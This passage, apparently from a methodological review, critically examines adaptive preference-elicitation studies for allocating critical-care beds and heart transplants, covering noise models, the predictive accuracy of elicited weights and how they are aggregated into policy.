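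Simulated respondents then compared the policies. After seven questions, the method always found the respondent's favourite if the answers were error-free, and always recommended one of their top six if the answers contained errors. No housing officials took part, so the test doesn't show whether a real official could weigh 17 attributes at once.

### A test with COVID-19 policies

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested the method by asking online workers to imagine helping a hospital decide who would get a critical-care bed in May 2020. The researchers had used British data to simulate 25 policies that ranked patients by age and days waited. For each policy, participants saw the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the survival rate and chance of getting a bed for each of six age groups.

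Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones. Some started with the robust questions and others with the random ones, and everyone solved three short puzzles in between. The researchers had computed the robust method's next question in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of earlier answers, so nobody had to wait. The software recommended one policy based on each set of ten answers, and at the end participants said which of the two they preferred.

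After removing careless and repeated responses, the researchers had 193 participants. Of the 155 who preferred one recommendation, 94 chose the robust method's and 61 chose the one based on random questions. Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21% advantage, the difference between 60.6% and 39.4%. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 100. The other 38 participants were indifferent, some because both methods had recommended the same policy.

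This is evidence that adaptive questions can help despite human error. However, random questions were not the strongest alternative in the earlier simulations, where the Bayesian method's recommendations ranked much higher. Participants also averaged only 6.5 minutes on the whole survey, or less than 19 seconds per comparison. About half said they worked in healthcare, but the study didn't recruit people responsible for hospital policy.

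Of the 193 participants, 128 had a unique series of answers to the robust questions. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign of varied preferences, but noise would also produce different series. The software chooses later questions based on earlier answers, so one mistaken answer can lead to quite different interviews for two people with the same values.

### Preferences over outcomes

The questions in the housing and COVID-19 studies were about whole policies instead of individual patients. Officials already compare whole policies. In *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020) describe how a US kidney committee examines the simulated results of candidate policies, such as the number of recipients in each age group, before choosing one.

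Zilberstein and colleagues used this approach for heart transplants. By contrast, in the official US exercise for allocation scores, people compare two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which matters more, without seeing how many lives either priority would save.

In one of the heart study's comparisons, recipients under policy A gain an average of 9.7 years of life, and 53.5% of patients who don't receive a heart survive a year on the waiting list. Under policy B, those figures rise to 10.4 years and 67.4%, which means 692 fewer deaths a year. But the transplant rate for patients from poor communities falls from 62.6% to 57.2%. The screen also showed the overall transplant rate, the rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance that hearts travel. Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call".

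Asking about outcomes leaves out some moral views. Someone may believe that a long wait gives a patient a claim to a heart, or that doctors should hold a lottery between similar patients. Two policies can have the same six results even if only one respects such a belief. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their study, that people can express preferences only about the features shown.

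The studies also differ in whether the options had to be achievable. Johnston and colleagues used only simulated policies, so that a hospital could carry out the one recommended. Zilberstein and colleagues used hypothetical combinations of outcomes, some of which may be impossible, because they wanted weights that stay useful as new policies become available.

### A search in two phases

The heart study's software estimates six non-negative weights, one for each outcome. In the first phase, it keeps a set of possible weights and computes a central point away from all the set's edges. This point initially gives each outcome a weight of 1/6. The software then constructs two profiles of outcomes that would be equally good under the central weights but differ in the most uncertain trade-off, and asks which is better. The answer cuts the set near its centre, with an allowance of 0.01 for error.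 This phase lasts at most 30 questions because the cuts are effective early on but can stall.

In the second phase, finding a person's favourite profile reveals their weights. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, and so do the squares of the outcomes in every profile, the outcomes in the person's favourite profile equal their weights. For example, with two outcomes and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the profile (0.6, 0.8) has a utility of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and every other profile has a lower utility.

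The software starts this phase with a list of millions of profiles and removes those that can't be the favourite under any weights not ruled out in the first phase. It then draws a small sample and asks for enough comparisons to sort it. It can infer from the order that many profiles outside the sample are worse than the best one in it, so it removes them without asking about them. It repeats this until only a few profiles remain.

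If the answers contain no errors, the final weights are within a distance of 0.05 of the true ones, and the average number of questions has a known upper limit. Small errors weaken this guarantee considerably because profiles near the favourite are almost as good. In the example, (0.8, 0.6) has a utility of 0.96, which is 0.04 below the best. If each answer can be off by 0.01, the study's settings allow a round of removals to discard a profile that is 0.04 better than the one it keeps, which is enough to confuse weights of 0.6 and 0.8 with weights of 0.8 and 0.6.

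The method did better than this worst case in simulations. Random questions did not reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. The two-phase method needed about as few questions as the most efficient competing method and had 30% less error when answers were noisy.

### How well the weights predict new answers

Twenty-six people completed the heart study, answering an average of 39.8 questions each (range 17 to 74). Each then answered ten new random questions, which Zilberstein and colleagues used to test the weights.

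| Tolerance | Agreement on all answers | Agreement without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The 91.2% figure allows a tolerance of 0.1, meaning that either choice counts as agreement if the predicted utility gap is smaller than 0.1, so it is not accuracy in the usual sense. The study's average weights put policy B ahead of policy A by only about 0.08. A person with those weights who chose A would therefore count as agreeing with the model, despite the 692 additional deaths a year.

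The 75.8% is hard to judge without knowing how often these people would give the same answer if asked again. If they would repeat only 80% of their answers, the weights predict them nearly as well as possible, but if they would repeat 95%, the weighted sum misses something important. Repeating some of the questions would have helped distinguish these cases.

Thirteen participants also explained some of their choices in words. The researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, including GPT-6 Luna, and asked them to predict the new answers. The best model got 79.2% right, compared with 82.3% for the weights. The difference is four answers out of 130, which is too few to show that the weights are better, but the models gained no clear advantage from the explanations.

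### Bounded error and logit noise

Bounded error and logit noise differ most on easy questions. The table compares an error limit of 0.1 per answer with a logit model with β = 20.

| Utility lost by choosing the worse option | Bounded error | Probability under logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | possible | 40% |
| 0.1 | possible | 12% |
| 0.3 | impossible | 0.2% |

Logit gives a mistake on an easy question a small but nonzero probability, so later answers can correct for it. Under bounded error, one such misclick can permanently exclude the true weights.

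Bounded-error models don't specify which answer is more likely on close questions. If a person chooses A over B ten times, a limit of 0.1 on the error in each answer still allows B to be better by 0.1, while a limit of 0.1 on the total error across all ten answers allows B to be better by only 0.01. Under a logit model with β = 20 and independent noise in each answer, ten choices of A in a row would have a probability below one in a billion if B were better by 0.1.

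The bounded-error approach never excludes the true weights if every error stays within the assumed limit, whatever the pattern of mistakes. The Bayesian approach gives each set of weights a probability that depends on the starting probabilities and the noise formula. *QUIVER* (2026) uses the ordinary logit formula with a noise parameter β. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) lists alternatives, including one in which noise grows with the distance between the options.

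A wrong noise model can also make software stop asking questions too soon. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* finds that stopping early can save many questions, but only if the model is reasonably well calibrated. Researchers also have to choose the limits on error, and adaptive interviews provide little evidence for that choice because they rarely repeat a question. Repeating a few early questions at the end would help measure noise, although it could not fully separate noise from a change of mind.

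Under bounded error, "too close to call" means that the utility gap is at most δ in either direction. It is the most informative answer because it limits the weights from both sides. Vayanos and colleagues can leave it out when they plan for the least helpful answer, because a strict preference always leaves at least as many possible weights.

This works if respondents use the answer only for nearly equal options. But in the coin-flip experiments, many people chose to flip a coin on pairs where almost everyone favored the same option when forced to choose. If someone in the heart study used "too close to call" because they felt torn or didn't want the responsibility, an allowance of 0.01 could exclude their true weights. A logit model needs an extra formula for this answer, such as those in the models of indecision, and could treat the answer as weaker evidence.

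Respondents rarely used the option in either study. It made up 12 of the 260 test answers in the heart study and 9% of all answers in the COVID-19 study, compared with 30% for coin flips between kidney patients. One reason may be that neither "too close to call" nor "indifferent" offers a lottery.

### From 26 people to one policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights. Each weight applies to the full range of an outcome, so readers need to know that range to interpret the weight.

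| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within one year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance travelled (less is better) | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

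By these averages, an extra year of life per heart counts as much as about 4 percentage points of survival on the waiting list. But the averages hide disagreement. The weight on hard-to-match patients has a mean of 0.10 and a larger standard deviation. This could happen if 28% of people gave it 0.36 and the rest gave it nothing, in which case the mean would describe neither group.

Making each person's weights add up to 1 assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong, an assumption covered in the earlier discussion of scale. It also makes the average weights depend on the range chosen for each outcome. Suppose one person gives two outcomes weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, so the outcomes count equally on average. If researchers double the range of the first outcome, its weight doubles for both people before rescaling. After rescaling, its average weight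 is 0.61, or 0.31 over the original range, compared with 0.39 for the second outcome. The second outcome now counts for more, although nobody's preferences have changed.

The sample is too small and too unusual to represent the public. The researchers recruited participants from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Even for people like these, the difference between the two largest weights could easily be due to chance. The researchers excluded another 22 people who quit after 8.3 questions on average. People who found the choices hardest may have been more likely to quit, which would make the remaining answers look more decisive.

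The researchers trained a policy on this average utility and tested it with US records from April to December 2019. It scored 0.95 of the hindsight optimum, against 0.66 for current rules, but these ratios depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 0.5 to every policy's utility would change them to 0.97 and 0.84 without altering any preference. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between current rules and the hindsight optimum, a measure that doesn't depend on the zero point.

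A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years closes 77% of the gap without a survey. Life-years per heart rise from 4.5 under current rules to about 10 under either the simple rule or the survey-based policy. This increase accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the survey-based policy's improvement. The simulation uses predicted life-years both to choose recipients and to score the results, so prediction errors probably exaggerate this gain. Compared with the simple rule, the survey-based policy mainly helps patients from poor communities, raising their transplant rate from 60.8% to 66.2%.
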